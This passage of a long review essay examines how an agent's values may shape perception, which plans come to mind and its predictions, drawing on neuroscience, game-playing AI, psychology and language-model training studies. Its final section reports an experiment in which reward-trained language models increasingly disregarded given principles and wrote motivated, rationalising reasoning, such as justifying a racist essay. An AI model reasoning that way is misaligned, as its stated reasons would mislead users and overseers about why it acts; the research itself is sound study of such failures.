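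However, not all of the map is arranged around rewards. *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* found that in a familiar environment, some place cells kept their position relative to the goal and others kept their position in space. An agent with both kinds of cell may be able to use the spatial ones to find a new goal while the others adjust.

Reward's effect on the map is also hard to separate from its effect on behaviour. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* points out that an animal with a goal moves in different directions, at different speeds and through different places. Its map may change because its experience has changed, which would be the loop described in the previous section rather than an effect of limited capacity. Even if extra cells do represent the rewarded place, this doesn't prove that the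 animal knows less about the rest of its surroundings. To show that, researchers would have to move the reward and measure whether the animal predicts or navigates worse in the places that had fewer cells.

### Does evolution favour true perception?

Evolution could also have shaped what animals leave out. Prakash, Fields, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and others argue that natural selection favours perceptions that track *fitness*, an animal's prospects of surviving and reproducing, over perceptions that track the truth. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash et al., 2020) defends this claim with a mathematical argument known as "fitness beats truth".

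Suppose pools of water contain no salt, a little, a fair amount or a lot, and that all four kinds are equally common. An animal gains 10 by drinking from a pool with a little salt or a fair amount, and nothing from the others. Its perception can sort pools into only two groups. If it sorts them by amount of salt, the two less salty kinds look alike and so do the two saltier kinds. Each group contains one good kind and one bad kind, so the animal gains 5 on average whichever group it drinks from. If it instead sees good pools as one colour and bad pools as another, it can drink only from good pools and gain 10 every time, but it can't tell a pool with no salt from one with a lot.

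The theorem concerns payoffs chosen at random from all the possible ones. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* gives a lower limit of (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1) on the probability that perceiving fitness beats perceiving truth, where *N* is the number of states that the animal can perceive. The limit is 80% for an animal with 11 perceptual states and 98% for one with 101. But real payoffs aren't random. Two pools that differ by a grain of salt are usually about equally good to drink from, so an animal that perceives the amount of salt can often work out the payoff.

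*Objects of consciousness* presents an earlier version of the argument along with comments from a critic, who finds it implausible that fitness and truth are incompatible. The critic argues that fitness requires someone facing a hungry tiger to perceive it accurately. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* reports a compatible simulation result, in which agents benefited from accurately perceiving the relevant aspects of their environment. Neither the objection nor the simulation shows that an animal benefits from perceiving the rest of its environment accurately.

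Perceiving payoffs can also lose its advantage when the animal's goals change. Suppose that after a long run the animal needs plenty of salt, and so gains 10 from pools with a fair amount or a lot of salt and nothing from the others. The animal that perceived the old payoffs now gains 5 on average, while the one that tells saltier pools from less salty ones gains 10. If the two needs are equally common, neither kind of perception has the advantage.

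An animal that can perceive four kinds of pool does better. It might perceive whether each pool is good for its ordinary need and whether it is good after a run. A pool with no salt is good for neither, one with a little is good only for the ordinary need, one with a fair amount is good for both, and one with a lot is good only after a run. Perceiving both payoffs lets the animal tell all four amounts apart, so two different goals are enough to determine the truth, as they were with the businessman and the activist.

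A defender of Hoffman's view could accept this, because an animal can tell the amounts apart without perceiving them as they really are. *Objects of consciousness* compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, where a blue rectangle stands for a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. Changing goals give an animal a reason to have a separate icon for each amount of salt, but they don't make the icons resemble salt. The lack of resemblance hardly matters for planning, since a model can predict just as well with any set of distinct labels.

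The reply depends on how quickly perception can change. If the animal could see pools differently whenever its needs changed, as a person can form a new construal of a room, two colours would be enough for any single need. If its perception takes generations to change while its needs change within a day, it has to perceive enough for all of those needs at once.

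## Do values decide which plans come to mind?

An agent that predicts everything correctly can still miss a good plan by never thinking of it. Suppose the businessman becomes an activist and wants to improve conditions on a dairy farm. He can predict the results of any plan and judge them perfectly by his new goal. The best plan is to organise a protest outside the supermarket that buys the milk, but after years in business he hardly ever thinks of protests.

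If each idea he has is the protest with probability *p*, the chance that he thinks of it at least once in *n* ideas is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001, he has a 9.5% chance of thinking of the protest within a hundred ideas, and he would need about 3,000 ideas for a 95% chance. A lifelong activist, whose *p* might be 0.1, would need only 29 ideas for a 95% chance and would almost certainly think of it within a hundred. Even if the two agree completely about what the protest would achieve and how good that would be, the businessman does worse, entirely because of his plan generator.

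The formula treats each idea as a fresh draw, but people build on their ideas. Suppose the protest takes three unusual thoughts, each with a probability of 0.1. He would need about 1,000 tries on average to have all three at once. If each thought improves his plan by itself, he can keep it and look for the next, as in Turner's sketch of a planner, and he needs only about 30 tries. But if the plan is no better until he has all three, he can't use his evaluator to decide which thoughts to keep, and he still needs about 1,000 tries.

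### How a game-playing program learns what to consider

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, plays the same three board games but has the rules built in, so it always predicts correctly what a move will do to the board. For each position, its neural network gives every legal move a probability, called the *prior*, and estimates how likely the player is to win. The program then runs many simulated lines of play. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

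*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

- *Q* is the average result so far of the simulations that followed this move, for the player whose turn it is.
- *P* is the move's prior.
- *N* is the number of times the search has chosen a move from this position, and *n* is the number of times it chose this one.
- *c* sets how much weight the search gives to trying moves out, compared with following those that have already done well.

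When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds the estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. Early in a search, the prior largely determines which moves the program tries. As *n* grows, the second part of the formula shrinks and the averages matter more.

AlphaZero learns its prior by playing against itself. After each search, it adjusts the prior towards the share of simulations that each move received. The network therefore learns to immediately propose moves that earlier searches needed simulations to find. AlphaZero was searching for winning moves each time, so its prior depends on the goal it had during training.

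Suppose a father wants the program to lose to his daughter. He gives it a new evaluator that scores positions by the chance of losing, and leaves the prior unchanged. For simplicity, suppose there are only two moves. An ordinary move has a prior of 0.999 and leads to an even game, so its *Q* is 0.5. Giving away the queen would score 0.95, but it has a prior of 0.001. If *c* is 1 and an untried move has a *Q* of 0, the search won't try giving away the queen until 0.001 × √*N* exceeds roughly 0.5, which takes about 250,000 simulations. With a prior of 0.1, it would take about 40.

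Once the search tries the queen move, the move scores highly and gets nearly all the remaining simulations. More search can therefore make up for a low prior, if there is time. But if the program runs only a thousand simulations per move, it never gives away the queen, and further training on those searches would lower the move's prior further. AlphaZero mixes random noise into the prior at the start of each training search to make it less likely that the search misses such moves.

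More search can't find a plan that the generator can't produce. It also can't correct mistakes in the world model or the evaluator, and it may expose the agent to more of them, as MuZero's failures without its usual prior suggest. The father may have a similar problem, because the example assumed that his new evaluator was correct. AlphaZero's value estimates come from games where both players were trying to win, so they may be a poor guide to a game where one of them isn't. He can at least replace the evaluator without changing the rest of the system, which may not be possible when a goal is somewhere inside a trained network.

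### Foods and months that come to mind

People may also use what was good in the past to decide what to consider now. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) proposed that options already carry an "evaluative load" when they come to mind, in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) tested a more specific version of this idea in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They suggested that people keep a rough average of how good each option has been, use these averages to call a few options to mind, and only then work out which one suits the present situation.

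In one experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the restrictions. For general liking, 66% of the foods scored above the middle of the scale and 13% below it. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%, but 85% of the foods they chose scored above the middle. General liking strongly affected which foods came to mind but had no clear effect on which of those foods people chose.

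Another 90 people planned a dinner for a friend with similar restrictions, knowing that they wouldn't eat it themselves. How much they liked a food in general still predicted whether it came to mind much better than its suitability did. But people tend to eat what they like, so they might have been thinking of the foods they eat most often. In a further experiment with 105 people, both liking a food and eating it often predicted whether it came to mind, but the effect of liking was nearly three times as large.

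People probably know more about the foods they like. To separate the effects of value and knowledge, Morris and colleagues gave people new values in the laboratory. They randomly assigned each month of the year a number of points from 1 to 12. Participants chose between pairs of months 132 times and earned money for their points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The instructions made clear that the points no longer mattered, but months that had been worth more were still more likely to come to mind. Among the months that came to mind, the old points had no detectable effect on which one people chose.

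This experiment separates the two routes in Turner's argument, by which values change either the data an agent collects or the thoughts that get reinforced. Participants saw every month equally often and learned the points for both months in a pair whichever they chose, so their choices couldn't restrict what they learned, unlike in the game with the beans. They had chosen the better months more often, but one version of the experiment varied how often people chose some months without varying the points, and this had no detectable effect on what came to mind. The months' past rewards, rather than how often people had chosen them, therefore seem to have affected what people thought of while pursuing another goal.

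The effect was small, though. Across three versions of the experiment, with 1,023 people in total, each extra point raised the odds that a month came to mind by about 2 or 3%. Going from 1 point to 12 would raise the odds by roughly 25 to 40%, not counting a separate tendency to also think of the very worst months. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half learned months that lost different numbers of points instead of gaining them, and this half showed no significant tendency to think of the better months.

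People also seem to find it hard to stop their old values from influencing which options come to mind. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want a host to cook for them, and others which they would least want. A liked food was over six times as likely to come to mind when people were looking for a bad meal as a disliked food was when they were looking for a good one. This may be because there are more likeable meals than unpleasant ones. A version with months avoided that problem and gave a similar result, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two rounds of data when each was taken by itself.

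Simulations suggest why people might think this way. In one, an agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Checking how good an action would be in the present situation took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. The agent could check every action and act once, or check none and act 41 times. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, it earned the most by checking between 2 and 12 of the actions that had been best in the past, even when the correlation between past and present value was only 0.25. An agent whose goals are fairly stable can therefore benefit from a plan generator shaped by its old values, even though this causes trouble after an unusual change of goal.

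### What seems normal and what seems impossible

Values can also affect what comes to mind when nobody is choosing anything. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues asked people for the first quantity they thought of for everyday behaviours, such as the number of hours of television a person could watch in a day, to see whether the answers would combine what people think is likely with what they think is good. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz write in *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples* that adults' first answers in such experiments fall between the average and the ideal. Someone who thinks people watch four hours a day but should watch two would tend to think first of a number in between.

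Kominsky and colleagues extended this research to children in *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”* (2025), which tested 397 children and 189 adults. The *Supplementary tables* show the average positions children chose on a slider. Four- and five-year-olds' first answers averaged 68 when the ideal was high and 23 when it was low. When they predicted an item picked at random, the averages were 65 and 45. The ideal therefore affected their predictions too, but less than it affected what came to mind.

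Some options may not come to mind because they seem wrong. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) found that adults more often judged immoral acts to be impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. The same was true of irrational acts, to a lesser extent. Suppose a man's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Someone who had to answer at once might say that he can't sneak onto a train without a ticket, though on reflection it's obvious that he can.

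Phillips and Cushman found a similar pattern with other words, such as "could" and "might", which suggests that people in a hurry weren't just taking "possible" to mean "allowed". People's considered judgments about whether someone had been forced to act also seemed to depend on what they quickly took to be possible. If people don't consider that the man could have sneaked onto a train, they may think he had no choice but to miss his flight.

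Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the test and found the same effect. It varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also set the acts in a war, where killing enemy soldiers is permissible, but this didn't change people's judgments in the way the researchers expected. This leaves some doubt about how closely people's sense of what is possible follows the rules of a given situation. The experiments also don't show that people with different values consider different options, since nearly everyone disapproves of the acts tested.

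*If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, an essay in moral philosophy, describes vegans who don't think of eating animal products when they decide what to eat. A cheese sandwich isn't among the options they consider, so they don't need to reject it. The essay quotes the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see." Such a vegan could presumably still list the sandwich if someone asked for everything on the menu, so she hasn't lost any knowledge. But if she gave up veganism, she might keep overlooking the sandwich for a while out of habit.

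### Plans that begin with a loss

A person can also think of a plan and then drop it before thinking it through. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost them money. After learning where the moves led, the volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as they could. With eight moves, there are 256 sequences, too many for most people to work through.

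Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In one three-move problem, a sequence began with this loss and then earned 120 pence. The best sequence that avoided the large loss came to −20 pence. When the loss was 140 pence, the two sequences were equally good, so players could ignore everything after the loss without earning less. When it was 70 pence, the sequence with the loss came to +50 pence, so ignoring what followed the loss was a mistake.

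Players often accepted a large loss for a later gain when the problem was short. When the same three moves came near the end of a longer sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. Huys and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person may stop thinking ahead after any move, but is more likely to stop after a large loss. If a player has a 60% chance of stopping at the 70-pence loss, the model weights later earnings at 40%, so the sequence seems worth −70 + 0.4 × 120 = −22 pence, slightly worse than the alternative.

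The model's estimates showed this extra tendency to stop in 40 of the 46 volunteers. The tendency was no weaker in the groups where it cost money, so Huys and colleagues conclude that it is a reflex rather than a strategy for saving effort. The volunteers also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this alone didn't explain their choices.

Turner argues that a reflective agent's values steer what it considers next because the agent predicts where a line of thought would lead. The players' reactions to losses also steered what they considered, but without foresight. Planning that relies on these reactions depends on the current goal, because an outcome stops the search only if it counts as a loss. Someone who started seeking losses, perhaps to win a bet, might no longer stop at them. But if his reaction were slow to adjust, he would keep abandoning plans he now wanted.

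### Intentions that rule options out

A person may also ignore a plan because it conflicts with something she has already decided. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this idea in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. On his account, an intention stays fairly stable and guides what a person does. She treats it as settled when she reasons further, instead of just weighing it against her other desires at each choice. If a woman has decided to visit her sister in Leeds on Friday, she thinks about which train to take and hardly considers a concert in London that night.

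*Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract on memory and intention, argues that a standing intention removes conflicting options before the person works out their value. A filter based only on value couldn't do this, because a woman who intends to make a visit might enjoy a conflicting concert more. *Valuationism*, a rival to Bratman's view, holds that people consult their values at each decision and that intentions explain little. The abstract combines the two views by having intentions limit the options and values decide among those that remain.

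Valuationists could reply that the filter exists because it is valuable. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) makes a similar point about *heuristics*, or decision-making shortcuts: a person may use value to select a heuristic and then choose among options without comparing their values. Likewise, the woman may have learned that she gets more done and lets fewer people down if she doesn't reopen every decision. Her values would then explain why she has a filter, even when it removes something she would have enjoyed.

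In either case, an old intention can keep affecting the options after the values behind it have changed. *Beyond Deliberation* describes someone who chose a career, hasn't reconsidered it, and finds months later that it no longer appeals to her. The abstract suggests that memory gradually changes an intention while a person is thinking about other things. Her intention to take a particular job may become an intention to have a certain kind of career. She could then consider a similar job elsewhere, which she would once have ruled out. This proposal is theoretical, though it draws on research about memory, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could ask people to list their options before and after a delay, and check whether the list grows as they forget details of the original plan.

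### Do language models lose solutions in training?

A language model's word probabilities also determine which solutions it tends to write for a mathematics problem. Developers often train models on such problems by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training teaches models new solutions or makes them better at producing ones they could already write.

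They used a measure called *pass@k*, the proportion of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Since a single success is enough, pass@k measures what the model can propose when a perfect evaluator picks the answer. To estimate it for one problem, Yue and colleagues collected *n* attempts, of which *c* were correct, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* wrong attempts) / (ways to choose *k* of all *n* attempts)

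If 2 out of 10 attempts are correct, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Training can make a model more likely to solve problems on a single attempt but less likely to solve them given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 10% of its attempts and a hard one on 1%. After training, it solves the easy problem on 90% of its attempts and never solves the hard one. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, has fallen from about 96% to 50%.

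Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, and in programming and visual problems. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it got right in an easier collection, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. Programming problems are hard to solve by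 luck because the code has to pass a series of tests.

Over many attempts, a trained model solved fewer problems than its base model, even after Yue and colleagues made its output more random to match the variety of the base model's. Trained models usually give less varied answers, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why extra attempts help them less.

Training didn't always cause this narrowing. In a comparison of six training methods, three of the trained models did very slightly better than the base model when given 256 attempts at each of the 821 test problems. All six did slightly better on an easier set. Most of the loss in the table came late in training, so the amount of training may matter more than the method.

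The sampling calculation helps explain why this kind of training might add few new solutions. In these comparisons, the model wrote solutions to each problem in groups of eight. If it produces a correct solution with probability 0.001, one will appear in only 0.8% of those groups, and training can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes. Yue and colleagues point out that programs such as AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of good play and kept improving. But a language model has far more options at each step, so it relies on its earlier training to write anything sensible and rarely departs far from it. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did increase the range of problems a model could solve, because the stronger model supplied new solutions.

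These experiments don't measure how much a change of goal would hurt a model's performance. Both the base model and the trained one had to find correct answers, which the training had rewarded. To see whether the training left blind spots, one could ask both models for something else, such as an unusual proof or a deliberate mistake that would fool a student. The models were also small and are now old, and they were rewarded after a single answer, without a chance to try something and respond to the result.

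Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model beyond its starting point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can do so if it follows a curriculum. The order of problems might matter because a model can learn from easier problems the skills that a harder one combines. Suppose a hard problem needs three tricks, and a model uses each with probability 0.1, so it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts. If it first practises on easier problems that need one trick each, it succeeds on one attempt in ten, and training can reinforce the trick it used. Once the probability of each trick reaches 0.5, the model solves the hard problem on one attempt in eight.

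## Do desires distort predictions?

Two football fans watch a shot hit the goal line and disagree about whether the whole ball crossed it. The fan whose team took the shot is sure it did. People with different values often look in different places and remember different things, but these two watched the same shot. Her wish for a goal may have made one seem more likely to her. Psychologists call this *wishful thinking*, or *motivated reasoning* when someone argues her way to the conclusion she wants. It would be the most direct way for values to affect predictions, because the agent's evidence could stay the same.

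### Belief, report and background knowledge

The fan may have a *biased belief*, meaning that she is more confident of a goal than she would be with the same evidence if she didn't care. Or she may give a *biased report*, saying "goal" out of loyalty even though she thinks the ball probably stayed out. Or she may know more than the other fan. If she has watched this striker for years and knows that his shots tend to spin forward when they land, she has a good reason, unrelated to what she wants, to expect a goal.

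Researchers can rule out differences in knowledge by randomly assigning the outcome each person will want, for example by placing a bet on her behalf. To discourage biased reports, they can pay her for correct answers and settle the bet by what happened, so that she gains nothing by giving the answer she hopes for. Some people may still give that answer and forgo the money, so researchers can also measure something people don't deliberately control, such as how their eyes follow a moving object. They should also check where people look, because people who want different outcomes may watch different parts of the same scene.

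### When a false belief pays

A false forecast usually leads to worse decisions, but Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) point out in *Optimal Expectations* that it can also make people happier, because they enjoy looking forward to good things. In their model, a person has the beliefs that make her happiest on average over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and what really happens to her.

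Suppose a stallholder is buying stock for a fair next week. Ice cream will sell if it is sunny and umbrellas will sell if it rains, and the true chance of sun is 50%. The more likely she thinks sun is, the more of her budget she spends on ice cream. If she overestimates the chance of sun by *d*, her choice of stock costs her £100 × *d*² on average. She also loves sunny days, and each extra percentage point of confidence gives her 20p worth of pleasure during the week. Her net gain from the false belief is

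£20 × *d* − £100 × *d*²

| Overestimate | Pleasure | Cost of worse stock | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | £0.20 | £0.01 | £0.19 |
| 10 points | £2.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 20 points | £4.00 | £4.00 | £0.00 |
| 30 points | £6.00 | £9.00 | −£3.00 |

She is best off believing that the chance of sun is 60%. Overestimating the chance by one point barely reduces her sales, because her stock is still nearly right, but it gives her pleasure straight away. Brunnermeier and Parker show that this is typical of small distortions. If her stock were worth five times as much, the best overestimate would be only 2 points, so the model predicts that people are more realistic when mistakes cost more.

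Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that the distortion happens unconsciously, so the stallholder doesn't know that her belief is false. They also limit the distortion to probabilities. She still knows what each choice of stock would earn in each kind of weather, and she can't believe that something impossible will happen, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. Her planning still follows expected utility theory, but her utilities have already affected her probabilities.

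A second stallholder runs the same business but dislikes sun as much as the first loves it, so she is best off believing that the chance of sun is 40%. If she adopted the first woman's forecast, she would dread the heat all week and be £4 worse off than with her own. The two couriers at the drawbridge could swap forecasts without loss, but these two women can't, because a forecast also gives them pleasure or dread.

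### Patterns that bring a shock

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether dread distorts judgment. In their first experiment, 60 people saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks of trials, a left tilt was followed by a mild electric shock a third of the time, and in others a right tilt was. People's answers did not affect whether they were shocked, but they could win up to €20 for accuracy.

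People were right about 72% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 69% of the time when it was threatening. Three online experiments used losses of money instead of shocks:

| Threat | Task | People | Drop in accuracy for threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Judge one tilted patch | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Loss | Judge one tilted patch | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Loss | Judge a series of eight patches | 426 | 4.3 points |
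| Loss | Say whether more dots are red or blue | 407 | 8.5 points |

Average accuracy across all participants was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Differences in knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same people saw both kinds. When the threat switched from one pattern to the other, the bias switched too, so it depended on what people currently feared.

Engelmann and colleagues have their own model of how much people distort their beliefs. It is similar to the stallholder's calculation but adds the mental effort of fooling oneself:

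wishful thinking = 2 × dread / (prize for accuracy + 2 × difficulty of fooling oneself)

People fool themselves less easily when the evidence is clear, so the model predicts more wishful thinking about ambiguous patterns. All four experiments confirmed this. In the experiment with shocks, accuracy dropped by about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others.

The model's other predictions were less accurate. In the second experiment, raising the prize from 10p to £8 left the drop in accuracy at about 17 points. The model makes wishful thinking proportional to dread, but raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 increased the drop by 2.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Dread may not have risen in proportion to the loss, since people's average rating of their own anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Even so, people showed little sign of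 weighing the comfort of wishful thinking against its cost. Their bias looks more like a reflex, as did the tendency of Huys and colleagues' volunteers to stop planning once they came to a large loss.

In the dot task, where people had up to 40 seconds to examine the dots, bigger prizes did reduce wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate. They probably had clearer evidence, which made it harder to fool themselves. When people can't improve their evidence, paying them to be realistic may have little effect. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Simmons and Massey, in which offering up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct football fans' excessive optimism about their own team.

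In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same kind of outcome, described as either a loss or a gain. They again showed wishful thinking about losses but were pessimistic about gains. Fear of a bad outcome therefore seems to distort judgment more reliably than hope for a good one. This may be why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered gains, had mixed results.

According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found wishful thinking when people said what would happen, but not when they stated their confidence or gave probabilities. We would expect this if people who are unsure name the outcome they prefer. But in the experiment with shocks, people also rated their confidence, and these ratings were about as biased as their answers, even though honest ratings earned them more on average. This makes it less likely that the bias was only in what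 people reported.

The people in these experiments couldn't do anything about the shock or the loss. A planner has to predict the results of its own actions, and a comforting mistake about those could do more harm. The experiments don't show whether people are as biased when they could use an accurate forecast to avoid the danger.

### Seeing or saying?

Some psychologists believe that desire can change what people see. In a 2019 experiment, 30 people in a brain scanner judged whether blended pictures contained more of a face or more of a scene. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet on one or the other. The volunteer won 40 cents if the bet was right, lost 40 cents if it was wrong, and earned 10 cents for judging the picture correctly. People leaned towards the answer their teammate had bet on. When an opponent placed the bet, they leaned away from the opponent's choice, so simply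 reading the word "face" beforehand can't explain the bias. Another 28 people showed the same pattern outside the scanner. The more biased people were, the less they earned (correlation −0.49).

The researchers used a *drift diffusion model* to separate bias in what people saw from bias in what they reported. The model works like a needle that starts between "face" and "scene" and moves as evidence comes in, until it reaches one of them and the person answers. If the needle starts closer to the preferred answer, the person is readier to give it. If it moves faster towards the preferred answer, the evidence itself seems to count for more in that direction. These two biases have different effects on how long people take to answer. The best-fitting model included both, and brain activity typical of seeing a face or a scene was stronger when people wanted to see that kind of image.

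In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) dispute this kind of evidence. The needle might also move faster because a person becomes more ready to give one answer while deciding. Moving one's eyes or preparing a response can alter activity in the same brain areas.

In one experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. The eyes tend to follow the speed a person perceives, so a change in perception should affect both the eye movements and the answers. In the second half of the experiment, people earned 10 cents for correctly naming one of the dots and 1 cent for correctly naming the other. On a scale where zero means no bias, their answers shifted towards the 10-cent dot by an average of 1.75, but their eye movements shifted by only 0.04.

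This shows that people can give biased answers without any detectable change in what they see. But the experiment isn't a good test of wishful thinking, because the reward depended on the answer. Suppose a volunteer thinks there is a 20% chance that the better-paid dot was faster. Naming it earns her 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents on average, and naming the other earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 cents. She should name the better-paid dot even if she doesn't care which was faster. The bets on faces and scenes, and the shocks, gave people no such reason to bias their answers. With only 20 volunteers, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on the eyes.

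Wolf and colleagues' other experiments raise a more serious problem for the study of faces and scenes. They showed people blends of faces and houses, along with drawings that could be seen as either of two things, such as a seal or a donkey. When 16 people looked freely, their gaze tended to move shortly before their perception switched. Another 24 had to keep their eyes on one spot, and the choice of spot affected what they saw. A blend seemed evenly balanced at 43% face when they looked between the face's eyes, compared with 49% when they looked at a prominent part of the house.

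So someone who hopes to see a face might look where the face is clearest, and then correctly conclude that her evidence favours a face. Her desire would have changed what she observed, just as a customer's opinion of a restaurant determines whether she tries it again, though much faster. This doesn't easily explain the shock results, because people saw a single patch too briefly to look around it. It might explain some of the bias about the dots, if people counted the harmless colour more carefully.

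### News about one's own future

Researchers also disagree about how people respond to good and bad news. Sharot, Korn and Dolan claimed in 2011, according to Engelmann and colleagues, that people give too little weight to bad news about their future lives. Critics, including Shah and colleagues in 2016 and Burton and colleagues in 2022, have argued that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same results.

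Suppose a non-smoker knows that his risk of a disease is half the average, and a smoker knows that hers is twice the average. He thinks the average is 20%, so he puts his own risk at 10%. She thinks it is 40%, so she puts hers at 80%. If both then learn that the average is 30%, his estimate should rise to 15% and hers should fall to 60%.

Both of them were wrong about the average by 10 points, but the good news moved the smoker by 20 points and the bad news moved the non-smoker by only 5. Both responded exactly as they should have, and the difference comes from what they already knew about themselves. An observer might mistakenly conclude that people pay more attention to good news.

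Engelmann and colleagues also object that these studies didn't experimentally vary whether the news was good or bad. People who get bad news about their risk usually started with a lower estimate than people who get good news, and they may have had sound reasons for that estimate. A better test would give the same news to people with the same prior beliefs and randomly vary whether they had reason to welcome it.

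### Checking the results one dislikes

People may also use their reasoning skills to reach a conclusion they want. Kahan and colleagues (2017) studied *motivated numeracy*, the idea that people use their skill with numbers to defend their political group's views. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes how this might happen. A person sees results that challenge her political identity, and an unspoken rule about what people like her believe guides each step of her reasoning until she "finds" a flaw in her conclusions so far. On this account, her reasoning becomes more biased the longer it continues.

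Suppose a table shows that crime fell in 200 towns that adopted a policy and rose in 100, while it fell in 90 towns that didn't adopt it and rose in 15. Crime fell in 67% of the towns with the policy and 86% of the others, but at a glance the policy seems to work because 200 is the biggest number. A supporter of the policy might stop at that first impression, while an opponent works out the percentages.

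This could happen even if neither of them cared about the answer. Suppose first impressions of such tables are right 70% of the time. If the supporter was already 80% confident that the policy works, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 90%, and she has little reason to check. If the opponent was 20% confident, it raises his to 37%. He still expects the policy to fail, so it makes sense for him to check. People who are good with numbers gain the most from checking, so the gap between the two sides could be widest among them.

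Researchers dispute the findings on motivated numeracy, and Persson and colleagues published a replication in 2021. Even a perfect replication couldn't fully separate a political wish from a prior belief, because nobody can assign political loyalties at random. Conjecture also points to the extra scrutiny people give to evidence that threatens their values, but this is weak support for its view because surprising results deserve a second look whether or not they are welcome.

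### Reasons that follow rewards

With language models, researchers can avoid the problem of unequal knowledge by giving copies of the same model different rewards. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model made by Meta. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests. A second learned to recommend safe options over risky ones, and a third learned the reverse. A fourth learned to recommend immediate benefits, and a fifth learned to recommend larger, later ones.

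The training had three steps, which Howe and Carroll repeated ten times:

1. For each request, the model wrote 16 replies, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program or another copy of the model scored the replies by whether they did what the researchers wanted to reward.
3. Training made the model more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write replies like the lowest-scoring one.

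Howe and Carroll then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned. The model trained to prefer immediate benefits, for example, was told to favour long-term ones. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 of the replies, giving the same score as Gemini on 27 and a score within one point of Gemini's on 46.

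In all five cases, the models followed the principles less as training went on, and their reasoning became more motivated. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on one small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the main version, they also asked the model what it thought the correct answer was before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged it to rationalise. Without that request, the reasoning usually still became more motivated over training, though less steadily.

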